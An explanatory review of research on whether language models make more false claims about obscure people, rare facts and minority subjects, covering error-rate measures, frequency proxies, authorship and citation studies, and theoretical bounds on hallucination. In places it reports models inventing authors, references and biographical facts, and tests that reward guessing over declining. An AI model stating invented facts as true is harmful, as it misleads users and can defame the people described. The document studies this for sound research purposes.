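# Whether AI Language Models Make More False Claims About Obscure People and Minority Subjects

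## What counts as a confabulation, and how its rate is compared between groups

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When a user asks a factual question, the model usually replies in fluent, assured prose, some of which is false: a wrong birthplace, a book that the person never wrote, a conviction that never happened. Most people call such an error a hallucination or, less often, a confabulation. There is reason to suspect that these errors disproportionately affect people with little written about them, speakers of languages with little text online, poorer countries and marginalized groups, because they are rare in the text a model learned from. Testing this takes some care, because the same set of answers can show a higher or a lower error rate for obscure people than for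 famous ones, depending on which fraction a researcher reports.

### How a model comes to state facts

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of web pages, books and articles. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and training then adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them as a list. For example, a great many documents state in different wordings that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and training on them makes "Warsaw" by far the most likely continuation of a question about her birthplace. When a model answers from memory, it computes a likely continuation from its parameters without consulting any documents. With retrieval, software first fetches documents, often by web search, for the model to read before it answers.

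A model learns little about someone whom the training text mentions only twice, but it still learns what an answer should look like, since birthdays are always dates and dissertations always have titles. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces confabulation to this mismatch. Spelling errors vanish as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but no pattern in language reveals a particular person's birthday. When a widely used chatbot was asked about Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's researchers, it gave three different titles for his doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all of them wrong. Tests that count only right answers make the problem worse by rewarding guesses, since a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none.

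### Confabulations, and errors that resemble them

A confabulation is a false statement that a model presents as fact, without warning that it may be wrong. Definitions in the research literature often omit the lack of warning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal et al., 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

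Kim and colleagues also use "confabulation" in a narrower sense. The word comes from medicine, where it describes the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give, without intending to deceive, to fill gaps in memory. Kim and colleagues accordingly reserve it for answers that stay wrong however the question is reworded, and call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion". The distinction matters for explaining why models get rare facts wrong, but it matters much less to the person a false statement describes. The wide sense of the word covers both kinds of error.

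An outdated answer differs from a confabulation because it agrees with the model's training text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination test from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, it names Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had held the Games since, but it matches the training text. Cape Town would be a confabulation, since no Olympics ever took place there. *HalluLens* applies the same rule to human falsehoods. If some document in the training text supports a claim, the model has repeated the claim rather than invented it.

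Some tests draw the line elsewhere. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, grades answers against authoritative publications, so a stale answer or a repeated myth counts as wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that covers both approaches, provided each test states which reference "world" it judges answers against. That condition matters when comparing groups. Repeated falsehoods probably gather around much-discussed people, because somebody has to write a myth down before a model can repeat it. A grader with only an answer key will count those myths as errors about famous people, and the gap between famous and obscure people will look smaller than the gap in invention alone.

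Abstention is a reply in which the model states that it does not know or declines to answer. Studies score it differently. Kim and colleagues group hedged answers ("I am not sure but maybe ...") with refusals, while Jackson and colleagues count a question as not attempted only when the reply contains no answer. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI memory in healthcare, detects refusals by searching for stock phrases. An abstention can also contain false statements. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, then read 64 of the replies that counted as abstentions. About 17% of them contained a false claim about something related, which a scoring scheme of right, wrong and declined would miss.

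### The long tail and its stand-ins

In any large body of text, a small number of people, places and facts appear constantly, while most appear only a few times and make up the long tail. Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) note in *TailNLG* that researchers have not agreed on where the tail begins. Their own cut-off uses Wikidata, a public database that records statements about each entry. Within each category, such as artists, they separate out the best-documented fifth of entries, which hold roughly 80% of the statements, and count the rest as the tail. They then keep only the tail entries that have a Wikipedia article in just one of English, Italian and Spanish. The Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel belongs to the tail by this rule, while London does not. Another study could equally well draw the line elsewhere, so two findings about "long-tail people" may concern quite different people.

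Researchers would like to know training-data frequency, which is how often a fact or name appears in the text a model learned from. The companies behind the leading models keep that text secret, so researchers rely on a measurable stand-in, called a frequency proxy. Every proxy in common use is inaccurate in some cases.

Wikipedia page views are easy to collect for millions of subjects, but they measure reader interest, which can jump after a death or a scandal while the amount of text hardly changes. They also don't exist for anyone without an article. Bang and colleagues use a similar proxy, a score for how central a page is in the network of web links. They apply it to 44,754 Wikipedia articles marked as good quality, so even their hardest questions are about carefully documented subjects.

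For academic papers, citation counts can serve as a proxy for prominence, as in *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026), a study of authorship questions. The counts are stable and consistently defined, but they exist only for scholarship, and the same count means different things in different fields. In the study's full collection of 1.92 million papers, biology papers average 45 citations and mathematics papers 25. Zhong and colleagues checked the proxy against Google hits and against counts in two open bodies of training text, and on average both rose with citations. Raw search hits can still be misleading. A never-cited paper by one H. White, "Is this tragic or comic", returned 49.3 million results because the words in its title match so many unrelated pages. Common names can inflate the hits for people in the same way.

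Counting a name's matches in an open training corpus comes closest to measuring how much a person appears in a model's training data. Jung and Gonen search a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their search matches exact text, so they have to add up the counts for four capitalization patterns of each name. Zhong and colleagues found that punctuation alone can change a count. A name with several spellings in the Latin alphabet will presumably look rarer than it is. An open corpus is also at best similar to the undisclosed one used to train a commercial model. Name counts also don't measure how many facts the corpus contains about a person. A footballer, for example, may appear in a thousand match reports, none of which mentions where she was born.

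### Three error rates from the same answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about well-known people and 100 about obscure people. Each reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Errors per question are the wrong answers divided by all questions. Errors per attempt are the wrong answers divided by the questions the model answered. Errors when not correct are the wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, which shows how often the model makes up an answer when it lacks the right one.

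| | Well-known people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Declined | 5 | 60 |
| Errors per question | 15 of 100 = 15% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Errors per attempt | 15 of 95 = 16% | 20 of 40 = 50% |
| Errors when not correct | 15 of 20 = 75% | 20 of 80 = 25% |

Models make slightly more errors per question about obscure people than about well-known people, and about three times as many per attempted answer. Among questions the model doesn't answer correctly, however, the share it answers wrongly rather than declines to answer is one third as high for obscure people. All three comparisons are correct, so a claim that "errors fall unevenly" is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

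The reversal occurs because errors per question equal the share of questions that the model fails to get right, multiplied by errors when not correct. This gives 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 for well-known people and 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 for obscure people. The model lacks the answer four times as often for obscure people, but when it lacks the answer, it invents one a third as often. Errors per question therefore combine two separate tendencies, lacking the answer and inventing one, which can move in opposite directions.

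Published tests report different fractions, often under the same label of "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses errors per question. Bang and colleagues use errors per attempt. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the widely used SimpleQA test, reports the complement of errors per attempt, the share of attempted questions that a model got right. Jackson and colleagues divide errors by all responses that were not correct, counting partly correct answers as not correct, and *MedMemoryBench* uses a similar measure.

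The choice of measure can also reverse a result on real data. In the short-answer part of *HalluLens*, the small model Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of questions and GPT-4o declined 4%. GPT-4o had slightly fewer errors per attempt, at 45% compared with 48% for Llama. These figures imply that GPT-4o did far worse on errors per question (about 43% compared with 8%) and errors when not correct (about 91% compared with 9%), though it also gave six times as many right answers.

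Recent models show the same effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had a "hallucination rate" of 72.6% on AA-Omniscience, nine points above its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. But that rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Fable 5.1 had fewer of these because it answered 67.2% of questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, and Fable 5 to about 22%. On one 2026 edition of the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, but a model that declined every question would score 0%.

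The best measure depends on what someone wants to know. Errors per question measure how often a question about a person will produce a falsehood. Errors per attempt measure how likely an answer is to be false once the model has given one. Errors when not correct isolate the tendency to invent an answer, but they compare different kinds of failure. The rate for famous people is based on the few hard questions the model didn't answer correctly, while the rate for obscure people is based on nearly all the questions. The safest practice is to publish the number of right, wrong and declined answers for each group, so that readers can calculate all three rates.

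### Subject, language and asker

A model's confabulation rate can differ between groups in three ways, and an experiment on one of them is poor evidence about the others. The model may do worse on questions *about* certain people, such as a Kenyan poet compared with an English one. It may do worse when a question is asked in Swahili, whoever it is about. Or it may answer the same English question differently because of who appears to be asking, for instance when a user mentions her nationality or schooling.

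These overlap in ordinary use, since people who write in Swahili presumably ask more often about East Africa. An experiment can separate them by changing one and holding the other two constant. The direction of each effect also has to be measured, because a model that is worse at a language does not necessarily confabulate more in it. OpenAI points out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

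Among questions about people, obscurity and minority status are also separate, since many members of minorities are famous and most members of any majority are obscure. If a model makes more errors about female scientists than about male ones, the reason may be that less text exists about the women, or it may be something that remains when the amount of text is equal. Telling which requires comparing women and men who are equally documented.

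### Uneven rates and uneven harm

Groups with equal error rates can suffer unequal harm. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions a month about a senator and 20 about a shopkeeper, and that errors per question are 15% and 20%, as in the worked example. The model then produces 1,500 false statements a month about the senator and four about the shopkeeper. But a reader can check a claim about the senator in a minute, while the chatbot's answer may be the only account of the shopkeeper that a prospective landlord ever sees. Harm also depends as much on what the false statements say as on how many there are. Every error rate counts a wrong middle name, which is a nuisance, the same as an invented fraud conviction, which may be defamation.

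Abstentions also leave users without information, and error rates don't measure this. In the worked example, the model declined 60 of the 100 questions about obscure people and five of the questions about well-known people. If a developer trained it to decline more often, all three error rates for obscure people could fall, but users would learn even less about them.

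## Whether false answers become more common as facts become rarer

Two papers from 2023 set out the usual version of the idea that rarity causes errors. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered a factual question more accurately when more documents in the training text were relevant to it. Mallen, Asai and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced the PopQA test, which uses a subject's Wikipedia page views as a proxy for its frequency, and found that models struggled with subjects whose pages had few views. Zhong and colleagues summarize both results. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, adds that in the first paper accuracy on rare facts rose with model size, and that in the second retrieval succeeded where the model's memory failed.

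This work led to the claim that, all else equal, a lower frequency in the training data raises the error rate. "Frequency" may refer to how often a name appears or how often the text states the particular fact. "Error rate" may refer to errors per question, per attempted answer, or per question not answered correctly. "All else equal" has to mean holding constant the size of the model, the kind of answer the question calls for, and whether the model may decline to answer.

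### Naming the authors of a paper

Zhong and colleagues tested the claim by asking models who wrote particular academic papers. They drew 10 million records at random from the Open Academic Graph, a 2019 database of scholarly publications. They kept journal and conference papers that had English titles, no more than 20 authors and a matching record in the search engine Semantic Scholar, which supplied current citation counts. That left 1.92 million papers, most of them obscure, with a median of seven citations. Of these papers, 37% have two or fewer. The team sampled up to 100 papers for every combination of eight scientific fields and 13 citation bins, from 0–2 citations to 4,097 or more. The top bins contain so few papers that the sample came to 9,108 rather than 10,400.

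The test used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now well behind the best available models. Each received a paper's title and year, with an instruction to return only a list of names. None could search the web.

Scoring a list of names as simply right or wrong would hide partial successes, so the team counted three things for each paper: matches (*M*), which are true authors the model named; hallucinations (*H*), which are names that don't belong; and omissions (*U*), which are true authors it left out. The main error rate is

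error = (*H* + *U*) / (*M* + *H* + *U*)

If four people wrote a paper and the model lists three of them plus two people who did not write it, then *M* = 3, *H* = 2 and *U* = 1, and the error is 3/6, or 0.5. The error ranges from 0 for a perfect list to 1 for a list with no true authors.

For papers with 0–2 citations, the error exceeded 0.98 in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This formula counts omissions, which are not confabulations. A second measure, *H* / (*M* + *H*), gives the share of the supplied names that were false, and it changes with citation count in almost the same way.

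| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | False names among those supplied (mean of three models) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95% |
| 33–64 | 10.7% | 93% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 86% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4,097 or more | 0.01% | 24% |

The error rate is nearly flat across most of the citation range. Papers with 64 citations or fewer make up 89% of the collection, and at least 93% of the names were false in every bin in that range. The error rate falls steeply only among papers that most researchers would call famous. On this task, then, the models name somewhat obscure authors little more accurately than very obscure ones. Between the least and the most cited papers, the error rate fell by nearly 63 percentage points for GPT-4o and by more than 81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three models. Claude's drop was larger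 because its advantage lay mainly with well-known work.

Differences in field, publication year, title length and number of authors do not fully explain the link between citations and errors. In a regression that held them constant, each doubling of citations still cut the odds of an error by 34 to 36%. Odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of none, so a 90% error rate means odds of 9 to 1. Cutting those odds by 35% gives about 5.9 to 1, or an error rate of 85%. The same cut lowers a 98% error rate only to 97%, which is why the curve looks flat among obscure papers.

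Error fell as citations rose for every model in every field, but the strength of the relationship varied. The rank correlation between citations and error (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering) ranged from −0.23 for GPT-4o on materials science to −0.55 for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude on computer science. Zhong and colleagues suspect that much of materials science is behind paywalls or in PDF files that are hard to turn into training text. If so, a citation in materials science adds less text to the training data than one in computer science.

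Comparisons between people on the same paper are useful because the citation count is identical. Among responses that got at least one author right, GPT-4o missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. Later authors probably appear less often in the training text, since other writers shorten a long author list to the first author and "et al." The last author, often the head of the laboratory, had no advantage. For papers with only one author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false.

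The prompt demanded names, so a model with no usable answer could only guess. Because no model could abstain, errors per question and errors per attempt are the same number, and every response that isn't correct is a false answer, for famous and obscure papers alike. The curve therefore shows how often a model lacks a usable answer, but not how often it would have invented one if "I don't know" had been allowed. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may overstate how often a deployed assistant would volunteer false authors.

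### What the models had stored

A wrong list of authors may mean the model stored nothing about the paper, or that it stored something but failed to produce it. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues turned the 9,108 papers into multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. Each question offered the true author list and three false lists of the same length, made up of names from the same field. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, so the team rescaled accuracy as (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, which sets guessing at 0 and a perfect record at 1. GPT-4o scored 0.79 on papers with 0–2 citations, even though it almost never produced their authors unaided. The team concludes that these errors are mainly recall failures.

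That score probably overstates what the model had stored. Coauthors often come from the same country or laboratory, so their names tend to fit together better than names drawn from a whole field, and GPT-4o may sometimes have picked a list for that reason. A harder version of the questions partly addressed this by keeping the first author in every list and, in the false lists, replacing one other name with someone who had also worked with that author. The score for the least cited papers fell to 0.53. Even these questions may reveal the answer, because if the false lists replace different authors, the true list shares the most names with the other three.

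On the harder version, scores ranged from 0.53 for the least cited papers to 0.95 for the most cited, so rarity weakened recognition as well as free recall. If models stored rare facts as firmly as common ones and only had more trouble producing them, recognition should have been equally good for both.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether a paper's citation count could be estimated from a model's internal state before the model began its answer. As a model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it uses to produce the first word of its reply. Outsiders can't inspect these in commercial models, so the team used two open ones, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. A linear formula applied to the hidden state at the end of the question explained 62% of the variation in citation counts (on a logarithmic scale) for Qwen and 59% for Mistral. The wording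 of the title explained only 13%. The team estimates that this internal signal accounts for 67% of the link between citations and error in Qwen and 52% in Mistral.

Correlations of this kind don't show that the signal affects the answer, so the team altered hidden states directly. For each model, they took 50 papers that it normally attributed correctly and pushed the hidden state away from the pattern typical of correct answers. The error rate rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. Pushes of equal size in random directions raised it less, to 30 to 48% in Qwen and 48 to 52% in Mistral. Pushing toward the pattern did not correct wrong answers. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the model contains information about how well known a paper is before it answers, and that disturbing this information can change the answer.

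### Whose names the models invented

The invented names had roughly the same ethnic mix as the academic population. Zhong and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort surnames into 12 groups, then compared the invented names with the author names in their 1.92 million papers. Chinese names made up 16.2% of name occurrences in the papers and 17.3% of the invented names. Cramér's V, a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical, was between 0.031 and 0.035.

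Counting each distinct invented name once makes the skew slightly larger. English and other Western names appeared at 1.5 to 1.6 times their share of the literature, Korean names at 1.4 to 1.8 times and Japanese names at 1.4 to 1.6 times. Russian names appeared at 0.60 to 0.67 times their share, and French names at about three quarters of theirs. Surnames are a poor guide to how people identify, and the team uses them only for totals.

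This result offers only limited reassurance, because it describes the people whom models credit with work they didn't do, not the people who lose the credit. A model could replace Chinese authors with other Chinese names far more often than it replaces English authors with other English names, and the overall mix would still look representative. Testing for this requires error rates by the true authors' ethnicity at equal citation counts, which the analysis of invented names does not include.

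### References on less familiar disorders

Many people ask chatbots for references. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues tested GPT-4o on mental disorders that are more or less familiar to the public. According to Naser's summary in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), GPT-4o fabricated 28 to 29% of references for less familiar disorders such as body dysmorphic disorder, compared with 6% for major depression.

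This fits the claim, but the evidence is thin. The psychology news site PsyPost points out that the team analyzed only one output per prompt, even though repeating a prompt can give different results. Public familiarity with a disorder also differs from how often any particular reference appears. A less familiar disorder may have a smaller literature, so a model that keeps listing references will run out of real ones sooner.

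Naser's own audit of ten models found a similar pattern for newer publications. Requests for "recent and influential" references produced fabrications 74% of the time, compared with 55% for "seminal and foundational" ones, and all ten models did worse on recent work. New papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some appeared after a model's training text ended. Naser counts a reference as fabricated when three scholarly databases contain no close match, but a check of 75 such references found that eight were real. If the databases miss obscure publications more often than famous ones, this method will exaggerate the effect of rarity.

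### Medical codes

The most direct contrary result comes from hospital records. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 phrases from 272 discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalog that assigns a number to each clinical concept. The models often gave numbers that don't exist in the catalog, but they did so only slightly more often for rarer concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of nonexistent codes was −0.04, which was statistically significant but negligible in practice.

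Born and colleagues' correlation is weaker evidence against the claim than it appears, because it counted only codes that do not exist, and most false answers were real codes for the wrong concept. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that about 14% of its answers were nonexistent codes and about 41% were real but wrong, so the correlation leaves out roughly three quarters of its errors. They also estimated frequency from 100,000 other discharge summaries. Doctors often write "hypertension" in such notes but rarely write its SNOMED number, and a model can learn the number only from text that contains it, so a common disease can have a rare code. Finally, the correlation tests for a straight-line relationship. When a few concepts are extremely common and most are rare, it can miss an effect that grows with each doubling of frequency, as the one in Zhong and colleagues' data does.

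### Famous scientists and wrong choices

A different objection is that models err because they give famous names in place of obscure ones. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, then adds a fact that rules one out. In their example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, so a physicist who did not formulate special relativity must be Fermi. The researchers expected strong associations from the training text to override the deciding fact. To test whether fame alone was responsible, they scored each scientist on the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia article.

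Fame did not explain the errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every model setting erred less often on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2, set to think at length, chose wrongly 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. All eight settings also erred less often when at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame.

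This counts against the idea that models simply prefer famous names, but it is consistent with false answers becoming more common as facts become rarer. A model has to know something about the wrong candidate to rule that person out, and it is easier to know that Einstein formulated special relativity than to know what an obscure chemist did or didn't do.

Rarity can't explain how often models erred despite having the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues also asked about the two relevant facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low thinking setting, answered both correctly in 61% of the cases where it picked the wrong scientist. Across the eight settings, that share ranged from 36% to 80%. Allowing more thinking cut Claude's overall error rate from 24% to 6%, though its training text was the same. However, the models were forced to choose between two names, and Hu and colleagues don't claim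 that their account explains why models invent facts in open-ended answers about people they have no information about.

### Errors that grow with popularity

One kind of error becomes more common as subjects become better known. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago appear together very often in the training text, and the same association that lets the model correctly say where he worked also causes it to get his birthplace wrong.

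The team ran two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 12,293 incomplete sentences built from Wikidata to separate such errors from blind guesses. When a model gave a false answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. They called the error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, which meant the model had relied heavily on what it associated with the name. They called the other errors "unassociated". This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below their own average.

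| LLaMA-3-8B, by Wikipedia page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Total errors fell from 95% to 48% of answers as popularity rose, consistent with the claim that rarer facts produce more errors. But associated errors rose from 1% to 14% of all answers, and they made up 29% of the errors about popular subjects. Standard methods for detecting confabulation from LLaMA's internal signals worked well on unassociated errors, but on associated ones they ranged from no better than chance to mediocre. After the team trained the model to refuse, it declined 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones. Training models to decline questions they can't answer correctly may therefore shift the remaining errors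 toward well-known subjects.

### Founding years and guessable answers

A fact's rarity also doesn't measure how easy it is to guess. Li tested 201 models, which could decline to answer, on 1,400 factual questions, 557 of which came from Wikidata and dealt mainly with institutions and places. Wrong answers reached 37 to 47% on questions about when something was founded or opened, but stayed below 1% on questions about capital cities. Li attributes the difference to the form of the answer, because any four-digit year looks plausible. Part of the difference must also come from knowledge, since the training text surely names capitals more often than it gives the founding year of a small museum.

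The same questions show that a subject's prominence helps models more with some facts than with others. Li measured prominence by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover an entity. Correct answers about names rose from 30% in the most obscure group to 73% in the most prominent. Correct answers about years rose from 26% in the most obscure group to 53% in the middle group, then fell to 47% in the most prominent. That drop may be an artifact, because the most prominent group has only 39 questions and Li sorted questions into difficulty levels by which models could answer them. Still, the explanation for the widening gap is convincing, because thousands of documents mention a famous bridge but few of them mention the year it opened.

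Recognition of journals' founding years was 20 percentage points higher than the journals' prominence predicted, while recognition of places' founding years was 31 points lower. Li suggests that this is because bibliographies often repeat journal names and publication dates, whereas a town's founding date tends to appear in one "History" section while the rest of the web discusses its weather and sports teams. Li therefore proposes "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state a specific fact in retrievable form and attach it to the right name.

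### The version that survives

The claim holds up best when rarity is measured by fact rather than by name. For a given model answering from memory, the fewer training documents state a particular fact about a subject, the less often the model gets that fact right. This explains the authorship results, as well as those for medical codes and founding years, where the subjects were common but the facts were rare. It also explains how a model can be reliable about a politician's time in office but unreliable about her childhood.

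This version could become impossible to disprove. Li never observed effective mention frequency directly, and anyone can explain away an error about a famous subject by supposing that the relevant fact was rarely stated. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the documents relevant to the question, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and predicting errors from the count before looking at the answers. They can do this only for models with open training text.

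Rarity makes a model more likely to lack the right answer, but it does not by itself determine how often the model confabulates. Whether a false statement follows depends on whether the model declines to answer and on how easily it can produce a plausible guess. Plausible guesses are easy to produce for many questions about people, because birth dates, degrees and former employers, like founding years, have many believable values. An obscure person's biography therefore consists largely of facts that are both rare and easy to make plausible guesses about.

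## Why rare facts fail: missing from the model, or stored and not recalled

A model may fail to give the right answer about an obscure person for two reasons. The training text may have stated the fact never, or too rarely for the model to retain it. Or the model may have stored the fact but fail to recall it when asked. Most tests can't distinguish these cases because they record only that the answer was wrong, but the remedies differ. Longer reasoning or better training might help the model recall a stored fact. If the fact is missing, the model can only look it up, decline to answer or guess.

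### Facts seen only once

The argument that missing facts cause errors rests on a theorem from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which considers "arbitrary" facts, meaning facts that follow from no rule. Birthdays are one example, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the year *The Shining* came out as another.

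The theorem depends on how often a new statement will concern someone whose birthday the training text never gave. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. If we remove a random statement from the text and that person's birthday appears nowhere else, the statement would have been new to anyone who had read only the rest. The share of statements that appear exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will be new. The theorem uses facts that appear once only to estimate how many facts the text omits, so it would apply even to a model that had memorized every one of them.

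OpenAI's 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala co-wrote, extends the theorem to questions and abstentions. It concerns base models. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, before developers train it further to act as an assistant. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

- err is the chance that the model gives a false answer, or errors per question, when questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text.
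- *N* is the number of training examples, each consisting of a question and a reply.
- sr, the "singleton rate", is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by *N*.
- *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for birthdays.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. Take all the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*. *δ* is the difference between how often the model produces such replies and how often they occur in real text.

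Ordinary training keeps *δ* small, because if a model produced these replies too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its text predictions.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is picked at random, independently of the other answers. It also assumes that the training examples contain no false statements and are drawn independently from the same source as the questions. OpenAI expects even more errors when the training text contains mistakes or states the same fact in several ways.

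The 2023 version is much weaker for birthdays because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, which comes to 300/364, or 82 percentage points. It works better for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day.

### Two groups with different shares of facts seen once

Suppose a body of training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays for each of two groups of people, and that *δ* is zero. In the first group, 5% of the statements concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, compared with 40% in the second. From each of these shares, the theorem subtracts 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, and (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or 1.5 points. The base model must therefore give false answers to at least 3% of questions about the first group and 38% of questions about the second. A companion result shows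 that some calibrated model could keep its error rates to about 5% and 40%, so these minimums are close to the lowest rates such a model can achieve.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the groups get smaller:

| Statements about each group | 5% seen once | 40% seen once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | at least 3% errors | at least 38% errors |
| 1 million | no guarantee | at least 28% errors |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

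The theorem can't prove that a model must confabulate about a community with only a few thousand recorded birthdays, because the proof makes large allowances for chance. This doesn't mean that models make fewer errors about small groups.

Kalai and Vempala show that a separate bound holds for each type of fact, such as article references or social media posts. Treating each group of people as its own type requires the model to be calibrated within each group. A model could have a *δ* of zero overall while answering too readily about one group and too cautiously about the other. If *δ* were 0.30 for the second group, the guaranteed minimum error rate for that group would fall from 38% to 8%. The bound also requires that birthdays follow no pattern within the group. If officials had recorded January 1 for everyone whose birth date they didn't know, a model could learn this and guess correctly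 more often.

The singleton rate is also a share of statements rather than of people. If ten statements give one celebrity's birthday five times and five other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 50%, although five of the six people's birthdays appear only once. The bound therefore applies to questions that favor celebrities as heavily as the training text does. If users asked about everyone equally often, the error rate would probably be higher.

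### Why abstention escapes the bound

Suppose a model gives the right birthday for everyone it has read about and answers "I don't know" for everyone else. It makes no errors, even though about 40% of questions about the second group ask for birthdays it has never read. The theorem allows this because the model is badly calibrated. It declines in the 40% of cases where real text would have given a date, so *δ* is 0.40, which cancels out the singleton rate.

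OpenAI concludes that confabulation is inevitable only for base models. Developers can train an assistant to decline when it lacks the answer, though this makes it less well calibrated. Their training often rewards guessing instead. The bound therefore explains why a model initially tends to invent birthdays, but it sets no minimum error rate for the assistants that people use.

### Errors about facts the text repeats

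The bound also leaves many errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear several times in its training text. Their example is references to publications, since even papers that nobody cites tend to appear on CVs, institutional pages and several indexes. Yet in Zhong and colleagues' authorship test, error rates still reached just under 37% for the most cited papers, which the training text had surely mentioned many times.

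The least cited papers may be different. Zhong and colleagues found almost no matches for them in two open collections of training text, so some of their authors may have been missing from the model. But GPT-4o often picked the right authors in a multiple-choice test.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may be too small to store everything in its training data. The other possibility is that the model has stored the fact but can't recall it.

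### Telling storage from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built WikiProfile, a test of whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but fails to recall it. The researchers, from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and collected more than four million answers.

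One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test storage, the researchers gave each model the article's text up to Paterson's name and had it continue. In a second version, they followed the same text with a question about the bassist. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the graded answers were right in either version.

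The recall test consisted of four questions, asked without the passage. Two asked, in different words, who the bassist was. The other two reversed the question and asked which band Paterson had formed with the three musicians. A fact counted as recalled only if more than half of the graded answers to each of the four questions were right.

The researchers ran the recall test with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. They ran the storage test without extended reasoning, so that a model couldn't deduce a fact it had not stored.

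| Share of WikiProfile facts | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled | Not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 15% | 11% | 2% |
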